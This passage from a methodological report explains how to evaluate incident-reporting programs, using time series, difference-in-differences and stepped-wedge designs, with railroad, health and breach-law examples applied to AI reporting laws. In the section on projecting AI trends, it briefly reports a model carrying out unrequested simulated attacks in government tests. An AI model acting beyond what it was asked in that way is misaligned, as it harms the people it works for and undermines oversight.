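This mistake seems to occur in published work. *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* (2026) analyses reports of hearing problems in the US system for vaccine side effects, and gives an immediate jump of 2,317 in the reporting rate when the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. The published coefficients suggest that time was counted from the first quarter of 2018, eleven quarters before the vaccines arrived. If so, the jump was 2,317 − 119.5 × 11, or about 1,000.

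Estimating a trend also takes a lot of data, because a step is hard to tell apart from a steep slope when the counts are noisy. With equal periods before and after, estimating the trend roughly quadruples the number of events needed to detect a step. An industry with 20 accidents a year would need about ten years of data on each side to detect a halving, compared with two and a half if no trend were estimated. Even with about 80 accidents a month for four years, the railroad data could not firmly establish a 10% drop, because the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.79 to 1.02, which includes no change.

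### What to decide before seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several start dates, delays and shapes for the program's effect will probably find a combination that makes the program look good. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise making these choices beforehand, based on how the program is supposed to work.

Even the start date can be disputed. After California enacted SB 53, for example, companies had at least three months to change their practices before its main requirements took effect. One solution is to count the ambiguous months as neither before nor after the change. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) does this in a study of a pneumonia vaccine in Kenya, using a separate regression term for the three months of the rollout.

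The evaluator next chooses the lag between the first reports and the first fixes. If reports take a month to reach analysts, a review takes three months and engineers need two more to install a fix, accidents should not be expected to fall in the first six months. An evaluator who places the step at the launch will include half a year without any effect in the estimate. The evaluator should base the lag on the program's own timetable and publish it before the launch.

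The expected shape of the change depends on how the program is supposed to work. If people learn from reports, fixes accumulate and the rate should bend downwards gradually, which is a change of slope. If the threat of penalties makes companies more careful, the rate could drop in a step as soon as the duty to report begins, or even earlier. The shape is only a weak clue to the mechanism, because a single important fix would also produce a step.

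An intervention's effect on reporting can fade after the intervention ends. In *Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation*, Clegg, West and Anderson (2018) studied clinics where staff received an hour of training on reporting safety events, then monthly feedback for 15 months. Reporting rose tenfold, peaking in the first month. It fell abruptly when the feedback stopped and was back to its old level 16 months later.

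### Noise that the basic model misses

The basic regression treats each month's random variation as independent of the last. But one bad month often follows another, because an outbreak of infection or a software fault can last for weeks. This correlation between months, called *autocorrelation*, means that 24 months of data contain less information than 24 independent months would, so an analysis that ignores it will usually give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

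In the Kenyan study, Bottomley and colleagues had almost 13 years (155 months) of data on hospital admissions for childhood pneumonia. Every method they tried estimated that the vaccine had cut admissions by 26% to 28%, but even with that much data, statistical significance depended on the method. Ignoring autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring months, gave a 95% interval from a 12% to a 40% reduction. The Prais-Winsten method, which estimates this correlation and removes it, gave an interval from a 2% increase to a 47% reduction. Two other corrections for autocorrelation gave intervals that excluded zero.

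*Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) applied the six methods to 190 published series. According to Bottomley and colleagues, any two methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of comparisons.

Simulations can show which methods work, because the researcher knows the true effect. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) simulated 800 scenarios 10,000 times each. All the methods estimated the size of the effect correctly on average, but most gave confidence intervals that were too narrow because they underestimated the autocorrelation.

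The Durbin-Watson test, the standard check for autocorrelation, also performed poorly. In series of 48 points with a correlation of 0.2, both typical of published studies, it detected the autocorrelation only 7% of the time. An evaluator should therefore choose a correction in advance rather than use the test to decide whether one is needed.

Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Turner, Forbes and colleagues prefer restricted maximum likelihood for series of 12 points or more, and no correction for shorter ones. Bottomley and colleagues prefer Prais-Winsten. The first team simulated only continuous outcomes, such as average waiting times, and *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* (2023) calls for more research on counts and rates. Evaluators of incident programs mostly work with counts, so they have less evidence for choosing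 a correction.

Counts can also rise and fall with the seasons. If the months before a program include two winters and the months after include only one, having fewer winter illnesses could look like a benefit of the program. An evaluator can adjust for seasons by adding a term for each calendar month or fitting a smooth yearly wave, but either approach needs at least a full year of data both before and after the program to work well. In the Italian data, this adjustment barely changed the result.

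Another common problem is *overdispersion*, in which counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. This happens when one fault causes many failures at once. *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual* (2026), a study of malaria in Côte d'Ivoire, found that the variance of monthly cases was around 100 times what a Poisson model implied, so the model's standard errors were roughly ten times too small. Evaluators can scale up the standard errors or use a *negative binomial* regression, which estimates the extra variation. For the smoking ban, correcting for overdispersion nearly doubled the width of the interval, which then ran from 5% to 16% fewer admissions.

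An interrupted time series has no fixed minimum number of months. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that ten time points in total gave unreliable results. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, a series of 20 points could reliably detect a step of 30%, and one of 50 points a step of 25%. But these figures assume random noise equal to a tenth of the starting level. A Poisson count has that little noise only if it averages about 100 a month. At 25 a month the relative noise doubles, so the program's effect would have to be about twice as large to be detected.

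Adding older data doesn't always help. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including data from an earlier period with a different trend, because the projection should reflect the trend just before the program.

### Adding a series the program could not affect

A projection can't account for an event that happens at the same time as the program. If the railroads' accidents drop in month 24, a mild winter might be the cause. An evaluator can check by running the same regression on a *control series*, which shares the likely confounds but not the program. If accidents drop by 10% at the railroads with the program and by 5% at other railroads, the program's estimated step is a drop of about 5% (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95).

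Clegg and colleagues compared their six clinics with 18 others of similar size and specialty. Their health system changed its reporting software at the start of 2016, which could by itself have altered the number of reports. The change also reached the comparison clinics, so the evaluators could separate its effect from that of ending the feedback. Countries can also serve as comparison groups. *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions* (2026) compares trends in heart infections in England and Scotland after changes in national guidance.

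The control can also be a different outcome in the same organisation, as infections caught outside intensive care were for Matching Michigan. For a program about yard accidents, an evaluator could use collisions with cars at road crossings, which bad weather or a new accident form could also affect. Such a control is especially useful when every company has joined the program.

### What studies of reporting have measured

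This design has produced little evidence on reporting programs. In *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012) looked for rigorous studies of ways to get health workers to report more incidents. Cochrane's summary, *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, reports that they found only four, three of which were interrupted time series. One of the three found a significant increase in reporting, starting at nine months, and the other two found none. The fourth study, a before-and-after comparison with a control group, also found an increase. The reviewers considered the evidence too weak to guide practice.

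All four studies measured how many incidents people reported. Even if every one had succeeded, nobody would know whether patients were safer.

A larger study has the same limitation. *The effect of a system-level tiered huddle system on reporting patient safety* (Adapa, Ivester and Shea, 2022) evaluated short daily meetings in a US health system with 238 clinics and four hospitals. Front-line staff used the meetings to pass safety concerns up to managers and executives. Adapa and colleagues compared February to July 2020 with September 2020 to February 2021, leaving out August, and estimated that the meetings immediately added 778 reports a month (95% interval 311 to 1,245).

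The increase is large, but its cause is less certain than the interval suggests. Six points are very few for estimating a trend, and the periods cover different seasons. The baseline also includes the first wave of COVID-19, when many US clinics cancelled routine visits. The study counted total reports rather than reports per visit, so some of the rise could have come from patients returning. The meetings may well have encouraged reporting, but a longer baseline and an adjustment for the number of visits would have made the evidence much stronger.

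Studies with this design can also measure harm directly, and the results may be less favorable. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* (2020) evaluated changes to a ward where self-harm had already been falling for two years. It found no significant reduction after allowing for that trend.

Some studies are called interrupted time series but don't use the method. Svoronos and Fretheim (2015) objected in *Clarifying the interrupted time series study design* that it was "potentially misleading" to call two recent hospital studies interrupted time series. McCulloch, who had worked on one of the studies, replied that the term technically includes before-and-after studies, but agreed that researchers should use it more narrowly.

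A *run chart* plots results over time, often around a line for the average, and is easy to mistake for an interrupted time series. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (2025) uses a control chart, a more elaborate version, to show that serious events at a hospital fell from 1.6 per 10,000 patient days to zero. The chart compares later months with the average from January 2021 to June 2023, and that average would hide any decline already under way.

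### Whether AI trends can be projected

The design is appealing for AI because the new reporting laws leave few developers uncovered for a comparison group. But it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the laws, which is often hard to believe for AI.

One reason is that companies replace their models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*) and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). A monthly count can therefore cover several models, which can behave very differently.

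In British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Astra was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the gap in ordinary use may be much smaller. But even a new model that only doubled the incident rate would hide the effect of a reporting program that had halved it.

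Growth in use is another problem. Anthropic's chief executive said that usage and revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us': Anthropic's CEO looks back on Claude's meteoric rise at the start...* (May 2026). If incidents grew in proportion to use, an evaluator who projected that quarter's trend for a year would expect 80 times the starting count. If use then grew only tenfold, a program that did nothing would seem to have prevented 87.5% of the expected incidents.

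An exposure term fixes this only if the company records its hours of agent work and the kind of work stays similar. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Routine Adult Vaccination in Primary Care* (2026) cautions that a line projected from the earlier trend is only a statistical reference, particularly when that trend was steep. This caution applies even more to AI, where trends are far steeper than in adult vaccination.

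Changes in monitoring also disrupt the trend in recorded cases. Italy's hospitals were gradually adopting a more sensitive test for heart damage around the time of the smoking ban. A projected trend can account for a gradual change like that, but not a sudden one. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could cause a sudden rise in the count shortly before New York's reporting duty begins, by finding incidents that the companies' own monitors missed. OpenAI has disclosed six incidents, while California alleges more than 80. The two counts may rest on different definitions, but a count that can vary this much depending on who makes it is a poor basis for a projection.

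An evaluator could reduce these problems by following a single model version. For example, a bank that uses AI agents might keep the same version for six months while its supplier releases newer ones. If a reporting program began halfway through, the bank would have 13 weekly counts from before the program and 13 from after it, all for the same model. This would work for faults that the bank can fix within weeks, such as by restricting an agent's permissions. If fixes take six months, the bank will probably have replaced the model before they show any effect.

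| AI series | Could it support the method? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' attempts to reach blocked servers, at a company that keeps one model version | Probably | Software can log every attempt, and the company knows how many hours the agents work |
| Self-driving car collisions reported to California | Only for large effects | Reports are compulsory, but there were at most 22 in any month studied |
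| Losses of control at a frontier developer | Doubtful | Models, safeguards and monitoring all change within months |
| Critical safety incidents under SB 53 | No | Nobody counted them before the law, and there may be only a few a year |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | No | The count depends on news coverage, and incidents can take months to appear |

Even at 22 collisions a month, monthly counts of self-driving car collisions would have about twice the relative noise of the data in Linden's simulations. With 50 months of data and the same correlation between months, a program would have to cut collisions by roughly half for an evaluator to detect the effect reliably. Companies also report their mileage only once a year, so the evaluator would have to estimate how much they drove each month.

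## Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group of other organisations to estimate what would have happened without the program, whereas an interrupted time series uses the group's own past. An evaluator measures how much the event rate changed in each group over the same period and attributes the difference between those changes to the program. The earlier trend doesn't have to continue, provided that whatever else changes it affects both groups equally.

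With event rates, evaluators usually compare proportional changes:

effect = (rate after ÷ rate before, with the program) ÷ (rate after ÷ rate before, without it)

A result of 1 means that the program made no difference. A result of 0.8 means that the rate ended up 20% lower than the comparison group's change would predict. Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions, which gives the design its name. The standard error of the logarithm has a term for each of the four event counts:

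SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Because of the two extra terms, an evaluator who uses a comparison group needs more events in the program group to detect the same effect. The number needed doubles if the two groups have the same number of events, and rises by only 5% if the comparison group has 20 times as many as the program group.

### The parallel trends assumption

The design assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups' rates would have changed by the same factor if neither had received the program. The groups can start at different rates. A rail yard on a slope may always have more derailments than a flat one, but that difference cancels out. The effect of a harsh winter or a new national rule also cancels out if it multiplies both rates by the same amount.

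Difference-in-differences does not cancel out anything that starts in only one group, such as new track at the yard with the program. It also does not cancel out a change in how members record events, or an unusually bad year that only members had before joining.

Trends that are parallel in proportional terms are not parallel in absolute terms when the groups start at different levels. Suppose better brakes halve derailments everywhere, from 20 to 10 per million cars at one yard and from 10 to 5 at another. If the first yard also started a reporting program that had no effect, comparing absolute changes would credit the program with preventing five derailments per million cars, while comparing proportional changes would correctly show no effect. Most causes of accidents probably act proportionally, but the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

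Nobody can check the parallel-trends assumption for the period after the launch, because the program group's rate without the program is unknown. An evaluator can check it for earlier years by pretending the program began two years before it did. If this false launch seems to have an effect, the groups were already drifting apart. Passing the check is reassuring only if there were enough events to reveal a drift.

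### C3RS at four railroads

Ranney and colleagues used this design to evaluate the C3RS pilot, a reporting program, with accidents as the outcome. They had comparison data for two of the four sites.

At Site 1, the evaluators counted human-factors derailments, meaning those the railroad's own investigators blamed mainly on an employee's action, such as failing to secure a handbrake. The baseline covered 3.5 years, including the program's first six months, when it had not yet led to any fixes, and the follow-up period covered the next 4.75 years. The comparison was another yard at the same railroad, under the same senior manager. The railroad had suggested two yards, but the evaluators rejected one because it was running a competing safety program.

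At Site 4 the evaluators compared the area covered by C3RS with the rest of the same region.

| | With C3RS | Without C3RS | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (−41%) | 2.15 to 2.35 (+9%) | 0.54 (0.40 to 0.73) |
| Site 4, all derailments per year | 22 to 15 (−32%) | 391 to 234 (−40%) | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56) |
| Site 4, human-factors derailments per year | 3.8 to 2.2 (−41%) | 103 to 62 (−39%) | 0.96 (0.44 to 2.10) |

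The comparison groups suggest that the program at Site 1 was more successful than the one at Site 4, even though human-factors derailments fell by 41% at both sites. The rate at Site 1 ended up about 46% lower than the comparison yard's change would predict, while derailments at Site 4 fell about as much in the comparison group, which had no program. A before-and-after comparison would have made the two programs look equally successful.

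The effects and intervals in the table are approximations calculated for this report, not published results. They use event counts inferred from the evaluators' test statistics. These imply 205 derailments before and 137 after at Site 1, and 160 before and 196 after at its comparison yard.

Ranney and colleagues tested each yard separately instead. They found a significant change at Site 1 and none at the comparison yard, and took this as evidence that C3RS had worked. But a significant change at one yard and an insignificant one at the other do not show that the changes differ. If derailments fell from 60 to 40 at one yard and from 30 to 20 at another, both yards would have improved by a third, but only the first fall would be statistically significant.

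In this case the right test supports the evaluators' conclusion, because the interval for Site 1 excludes 1. Derailments would have to vary about four times as much as they would under a Poisson process for the interval to include 1. The evaluators also checked for clusters of derailments and found little sign of them.

The same test gives less support to the evaluators' account of Site 4. They wrote that the human-factors figures confirmed that C3RS had no impact there, but those figures include only 27 derailments in the C3RS area and are consistent with the program having halved the rate or doubled it. The intervals for the two sites also overlap, so the derailment data don't establish that C3RS worked better at Site 1 than at Site 4. This weakens the evaluators' argument that Site 4 failed because it ran the program badly, though their interviews also support that argument.

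### Did C3RS cause the fall at Site 1?

Ordinary bad luck in the baseline period can't explain the fall in Site 1's derailment rate, although regression to the mean is a natural suspicion because the rate started at more than twice the comparison yard's. If Site 1's true rate had been 2.87 all along, it would have had about 121 derailments in that period instead of 205, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

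A slower kind of regression is still possible. A yard can have several bad years because of inexperienced crews or a poor manager, then recover when the crews gain experience or the manager leaves. A yard with many derailments may also have more problems that are cheap to fix.

The intervals above allow only for chance in the number of derailments, not for this kind of drift. With one yard on each side, an evaluator can't estimate how far two yards normally drift apart. An earlier Federal Railroad Administration report, *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), gives a hint by comparing an unnamed C3RS site with two others. The unnamed site was probably Site 1, since people at the unnamed site and at Site 1 described a fall of about 90% in discipline cases.

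The number of cars moved between incidents rose by 31% at the C3RS site and fell by 15% and 9% at the other two. If yards without a program usually change by only 10% or 15%, a relative fall of 46% is large, but two yards are very few to judge by.

A more serious problem is that Site 1 had another safety program aimed at human error for at least part of the same period. Such programs may have large effects. The Federal Railroad Administration also sponsored a different program at Union Pacific's San Antonio unit, where the rate of derailments and other incidents fell by 81% while comparison locations showed no decrease.

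The evaluators replied that Site 1 had outperformed a similar yard in the same service unit, so something unique must have been happening at Site 1. That could have been the other program, unless the comparison yard had it too. The comparison yard probably did not, because the evaluators chose it after asking the railroad which locations had safety programs that might affect derailments. If it did not, the 46% is the combined effect of both programs and anything else unique to Site 1.

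Derailments with causes other than human error, such as worn track or faulty signals, could have served as a control series. They would also have shown whether investigators had started to blame equipment for derailments they once blamed on crews. Site 1's managers believed that C3RS could affect only human error and did not supply data on these other derailments.

The evaluators' best evidence that C3RS contributed to the fall in derailments comes from the changes Site 1 made. After receiving many reports about derailments, the site installed a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. Employees told interviewers that these changes were reducing derailments. The most reasonable conclusion is that derailments at Site 1 really did fall compared with the other yard and that C3RS probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

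### The sites without a comparison group

At Site 3, yard derailments fell by 20%, from 3.2 to 2.6 a month. The result narrowly missed the evaluators' threshold for significance, and another safety program was running there. The evaluators argued that the reductions at Sites 1 and 2 made it more likely that C3RS had contributed. But derailments fell by 40% without C3RS in the area around Site 4, so C3RS is not needed to explain a 20% fall.

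At Site 2 the evaluators compared months of high and low use. For derailments that resulted from run-through switches, they counted a month as high use if employees had reported at least one run-through to C3RS. They chose this definition because interviewees had said that such reports prevented derailments. These derailments were 30% less frequent in high-use months (0.56 a month compared with 0.80).

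This is mostly a before-and-after comparison, because about 47 of the 54 low-use months came before the program started. The evaluators also estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50% if the program years had not been so snowy. Their regression assumes that a month with twice the snow has twice the derailments. Adjusting for snow is sensible in principle, but the exact figure depends heavily on this assumption.

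The injury result at Site 2 is somewhat stronger. Train crews and other transportation staff averaged 7.60 injuries a month when the site was carrying out fixes that could plausibly prevent them, 18% fewer than the 9.29 a month at other times. Those other times included more than a year in the middle of the program, when many members of the review team left at once and injuries returned to about their old level. A steady downward trend would not explain that rise.

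But the evaluators defined high use differently for injuries and for derailments, and they worked with the site's own review team to decide which fixes might affect injuries. The disruption that slowed the program could itself have made work more dangerous. Injury rates at Sites 3 and 4 did not improve, and Site 1 did not provide injury data.

Later evaluations have not settled whether C3RS works. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that participating railroads sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently over time. This comparison is weak evidence of the program's effect, because safer railroads may be more willing to join.

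One of the largest US freight railroads has since run its own pilot, which could have provided a new test. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) set out to document how the railroad carried out the pilot and to suggest improvements.

### Laws that start at different dates

When places adopt a law at different times, those without it can serve as a comparison group for those that have it. For example, in 2003 California became the first US state to require companies to notify people whose personal data had leaked, and most other states followed within a few years.

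In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared changes in identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a disclosure law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier draft, which covered only 2002 to 2006, they had found no statistically significant effect.

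Using many states protects against the problem at Site 1, where one local event could have produced the whole result. For something other than the laws to explain the 6.1% reduction, it would have had to lower identity theft in many states at about the time each state's law began. Some legislatures might also have given the police more money to pursue identity thieves when they passed a notification law, but probably not all of them did.

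Two other problems probably make the laws look less effective than they were. People who receive a notification may check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which raises the number of reported thefts in states with a law. A national company that improves its security because of California's law will also protect its customers in Texas, so the comparison states get part of the benefit.

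*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of whether these laws work as "far from settled".

### How the usual regression can get the sign wrong

Evaluators of staggered laws have usually fitted a *two-way fixed effects regression*:

ln(rate) = level of the place + level of the period + β × (1 if the program is running, 0 if not)

Here e^β is the estimated effect. Romanosky and colleagues used a regression of this type, with a separate level for each state and each period. The regression works well if the program has the same effect everywhere and from the first day. But reporting programs usually become more effective as fixes accumulate, and then the regression can give badly misleading results.

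In the invented example below, both states would have had 100 accidents every year without the program. The program cuts accidents by 10 in its first year and by 40 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, joins in year 2 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| State B, joins in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

(For simplicity, this example uses subtraction instead of ratios.)

Between years 1 and 2, State A falls by 10 and State B doesn't change, which correctly suggests that the program prevented 10 accidents. Between years 2 and 3, the regression uses State A as the comparison for State B, even though State A already has the program. State B falls by 10 and State A by 30, so joining the program seems to cause 20 accidents. The regression averages the two results, (−10 + 20) ÷ 2 = +5, which suggests that the program causes five accidents a year, when it actually prevented an average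 of 20 in each year that a state had it.

The error arises because State A's second-year improvement of 40 enters the estimate with a weight of minus one half, so a larger long-run improvement lowers the estimate of the program's effect.

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) gives a similar example and calls a comparison with places that already have the program a "forbidden comparison". *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) proves that negative weights are most likely for early adopters and for the last periods in the data. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) describes the same danger for long-term effects. Early adopters and late periods best show whether a reporting program has had time to work.

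Newer estimators avoid the problem by comparing places that have just joined only with those that have not joined yet or never will. They calculate a separate effect for each joining date and each length of time in the program, then average these effects with weights that can't be negative. In the example, they would give the correct effect for year 2 but no estimate for year 3, because every state had joined by then. Estimating the long-run effect therefore requires some places to stay out of the program for a long time.

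Discarding comparisons also makes the estimates less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) proposes tests of whether the effect develops the same way for early and late joiners, so that researchers can keep the older method where it is unlikely to mislead. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, does not regard negative weights as necessarily disqualifying and objects to the word "forbidden". It notes that four of the best-known newer estimators still assume parallel trends, and a failure of that assumption could be a bigger problem than negative weights.

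There is strong reason to expect a reporting program's effect to grow over time, so the newer estimators seem the better default. For the same reason, the 6.1% estimate for breach laws should be read with some caution. Most states had passed a law by 2009, so the regression had to rely partly on states that already had one for comparison. The published average doesn't show whether this made the estimate too high or too low.

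### Few developers and many spillovers

The new AI reporting laws cover the same few developers, which leaves almost no comparison group, and those developers sell the same models everywhere. If a report in California leads a developer to fix a fault, users in Texas get the fix on the same day. Comparing incidents in the two states would therefore show no effect even if the law had prevented half the incidents in both.

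Developers just below California's threshold are a poor comparison group because they have less capable models and perhaps different customers, and many of them already had to report serious incidents in the EU.

Some developers might not join a voluntary program, but its lessons would probably still reach them, because engineers change jobs, companies publish research, and a warning about a dangerous fault is worth sharing with everyone. Multer and colleagues describe how one railroad responded to C3RS reports by creating training in which employees act out reported events, and other railroads adopted it. NASA also publishes C3RS reports, without identifying details, in a database that any railroad can search.

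These *spillovers* are a form of contamination and can hide most of a successful program's benefit. Suppose a program cuts its members' incidents by 40%, and outsiders who copy its fixes cut theirs by 30%. The estimated effect is a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.86, a reduction of only 14%.

Spillovers can also increase incidents in the comparison group. If members learn to block a particular attack, criminals may turn to companies outside the program, as some drivers moved to other roads when speed cameras appeared. The program then looks more effective than it is. An evaluator can look for both effects by recording when each outside company learned of a fix and whether attacks on that company changed soon afterwards.

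### Comparing the companies that use AI

An evaluator could instead compare *deployers*, the companies that use AI models. If 40 banks use agents built on the same model and 20 of them join a reporting program, a new version of the model will reach both groups. This removes the main obstacle to using an interrupted time series for AI, as long as the banks adopt new versions at about the same time and use them for similar work.

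But comparing deployers measures only the improvements that members make themselves. Suppose reports lead member banks to restrict what their agents can do, which cuts incidents by 15%, and also lead the developer to repair the model, which cuts them by 20% at every bank. Members' incidents fall by 32% (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68) and other banks' by 20%. The estimate will be a 15% reduction, because the repair cuts incidents by the same proportion in both groups. An evaluator could accurately call this the benefit of joining the program, but not the benefit of having it, which includes the repair.

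The comparison also needs incident data from the banks outside the program. C3RS evaluators could use accident records that every railroad had to keep, whether or not it had the program. Banks outside an AI program have no similar duty to record their agents' mistakes, so the organisers would need to persuade them to keep the same automatic logs as members, perhaps by paying them.

If only one large deployer joins, an evaluator may not find a single company that resembles it. A **synthetic control** is a weighted average of several companies, with weights chosen so that the average matches the member's record before the program. In this invented example, an equal mix of Banks A and B matches the member exactly for three years:

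| Incidents per million hours of agent work | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (with program) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member bank | 12 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Bank A | 16 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Bank B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | 12 | 10 | 11 | 8 |

In year 4 the member has 6 incidents per million hours and the synthetic bank has 8, so the estimated effect is 0.75.

Kesari's study of breach notification laws used a version of this method for laws that took effect at different times. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* reproduces the study's abstract, which describes identity theft reports going back to 2000. A long record matters because, over three years, several companies' histories can match another's by chance, especially when incidents are few.

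The method also fails when one member's record is more extreme than all the others, because the weights normally can't be negative and must add up to one. Site 1 had almost five derailments per 100,000 cars, and no weighted average of yards with two could match that.

With so few members, the usual standard errors are also unreliable. The evaluator can instead use a **permutation test**, which means repeating the analysis as if each of the other companies had been the one that joined, then seeing where the real member's improvement ranks among all the estimates. If one of 20 banks joins and its improvement is the largest, the p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%.

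This test can prove little with only a handful of companies. If one developer out of five joins a program, the smallest possible p-value is 20%, however much that developer improves. For Site 1 and its single comparison yard, the smallest possible p-value is 50%. If three developers out of six join, there are 20 possible groups of three, so the p-value can be as low as 5%, but only if the three that joined improve more than every other group of three. The p-value is exact only if the members were chosen at random. Otherwise it measures how unusual their improvement was, but not whether the program caused it.

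### Comparing types of failure

Even when every developer has joined the program, an evaluator can compare the types of failure whose lessons it shared with those whose lessons it did not. Matching Michigan's evaluators made a similar comparison between infections that patients caught inside and outside intensive care. If an AI program circulated warnings about agents that leak passwords but none about agents that delete files by mistake, an evaluator could compare those two types of failure.

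Suppose password leaks fall from 120 to 60 and mistaken deletions fall from 80 to 64. The estimated effect is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.98. The parallel trends assumption now applies to types of failure instead of companies, which may make it harder to believe, because a new model might be much better at protecting passwords and no better at handling files.

The program's staff will tend to send warnings about whatever type of failure has just surged, which would probably have become less frequent anyway through regression to the mean. Engineers may also neglect mistaken deletions while they work on password leaks, which would make the program look more effective than it is. A general fix that reduces both types would make it look less effective. To avoid choosing types because they have just surged, the staff could list several comparable types in advance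 and draw lots to decide which to share first, provided none is too dangerous to wait.

An evaluator with data on both companies and types of failure can combine the two comparisons. At Site 4, human-factors derailments fell by 41% in the C3RS area and other derailments fell by about 30%. In the rest of the region, they fell by 39% and 40% respectively. If C3RS affected only human error, its estimated effect is (0.58 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.82, or an 18% reduction in human-factors derailments.

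This estimate removes the effects of anything that affected all derailments in the C3RS area, such as a drop in traffic, and anything that affected human error across the region. But it now depends on eight counts, two of them very small, and its approximate 95% interval is 0.35 to 1.92. For this comparison to be useful, a program for AI deployers would need far more incidents than the number of derailments at Site 4. Automatic logs of minor failures might provide enough.

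## Stepped rollouts

In a *stepped rollout*, groups of organisations join a program on different dates until all have joined. If the organisers draw lots for the dates, the rollout is a *stepped-wedge trial*. In the cases of C3RS and the breach notification laws, places with the program may have differed from the others in some way that also affected safety. Drawing lots for the dates deals with this problem.

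In the invented example below, 12 companies that use AI agents join a reporting program in four groups of three. Their agents work the same number of hours every quarter, and software logs every incident whether or not the company has joined. The program cuts a company's incidents by 20% as soon as it joins. In quarter 3, the AI model's supplier releases a new version that causes 50% more incidents at all 12 companies. Bold figures are from quarters when the companies were in the program.

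| Incidents per group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 | **96** | **144** | **144** | **144** |
| Group B | 120 | 120 | **144** | **144** | **144** |
| Group C | 120 | 120 | 180 | **144** | **144** |
| Group D | 120 | 120 | 180 | 180 | **144** |

In any one quarter, groups with the program had 20% fewer incidents than groups still waiting for it (96 compared with 120, then 144 compared with 180). A simple comparison across all quarters suggests that the program did nothing, because the groups averaged 138 incidents a quarter without it and 139 with it. That comparison is misleading because most of the quarters with the program came after the new version, when incidents were higher.

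Published trials have made this mistake. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten analyses from 2010 to 2014 and found one that did not account for time trends at all. Only six reported how the outcome had changed over time. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, also list failure to adjust for time trends as a major shortcoming of published trials.

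### The standard model

Most evaluators use a model that Hussey and Hughes proposed:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

Y is the outcome for person k in group i during period j, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay.

- **μ** is the average outcome in the first period, before any group has joined.
- **βⱼ** is the effect of period j, which covers anything that changes for every group at once, such as a new model version.
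- **Xᵢⱼ** is 1 if group i has the program in period j and 0 if it does not.
- **δ** (delta) is the effect of the program.
- **αᵢ** is the lasting difference between group i and the average group. The model treats these differences as random draws from a normal distribution.
- **εᵢⱼₖ** is the remaining variation from person to person.

For counts of incidents, evaluators model the logarithm of the expected count instead, so that e^δ is a rate ratio. For the 12 companies, the ratio is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.92 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the counts have four times the Poisson variance, the interval widens to about 0.61 to 1.05, which includes 1, so the trial can't show that the program worked.

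### What the lottery adds

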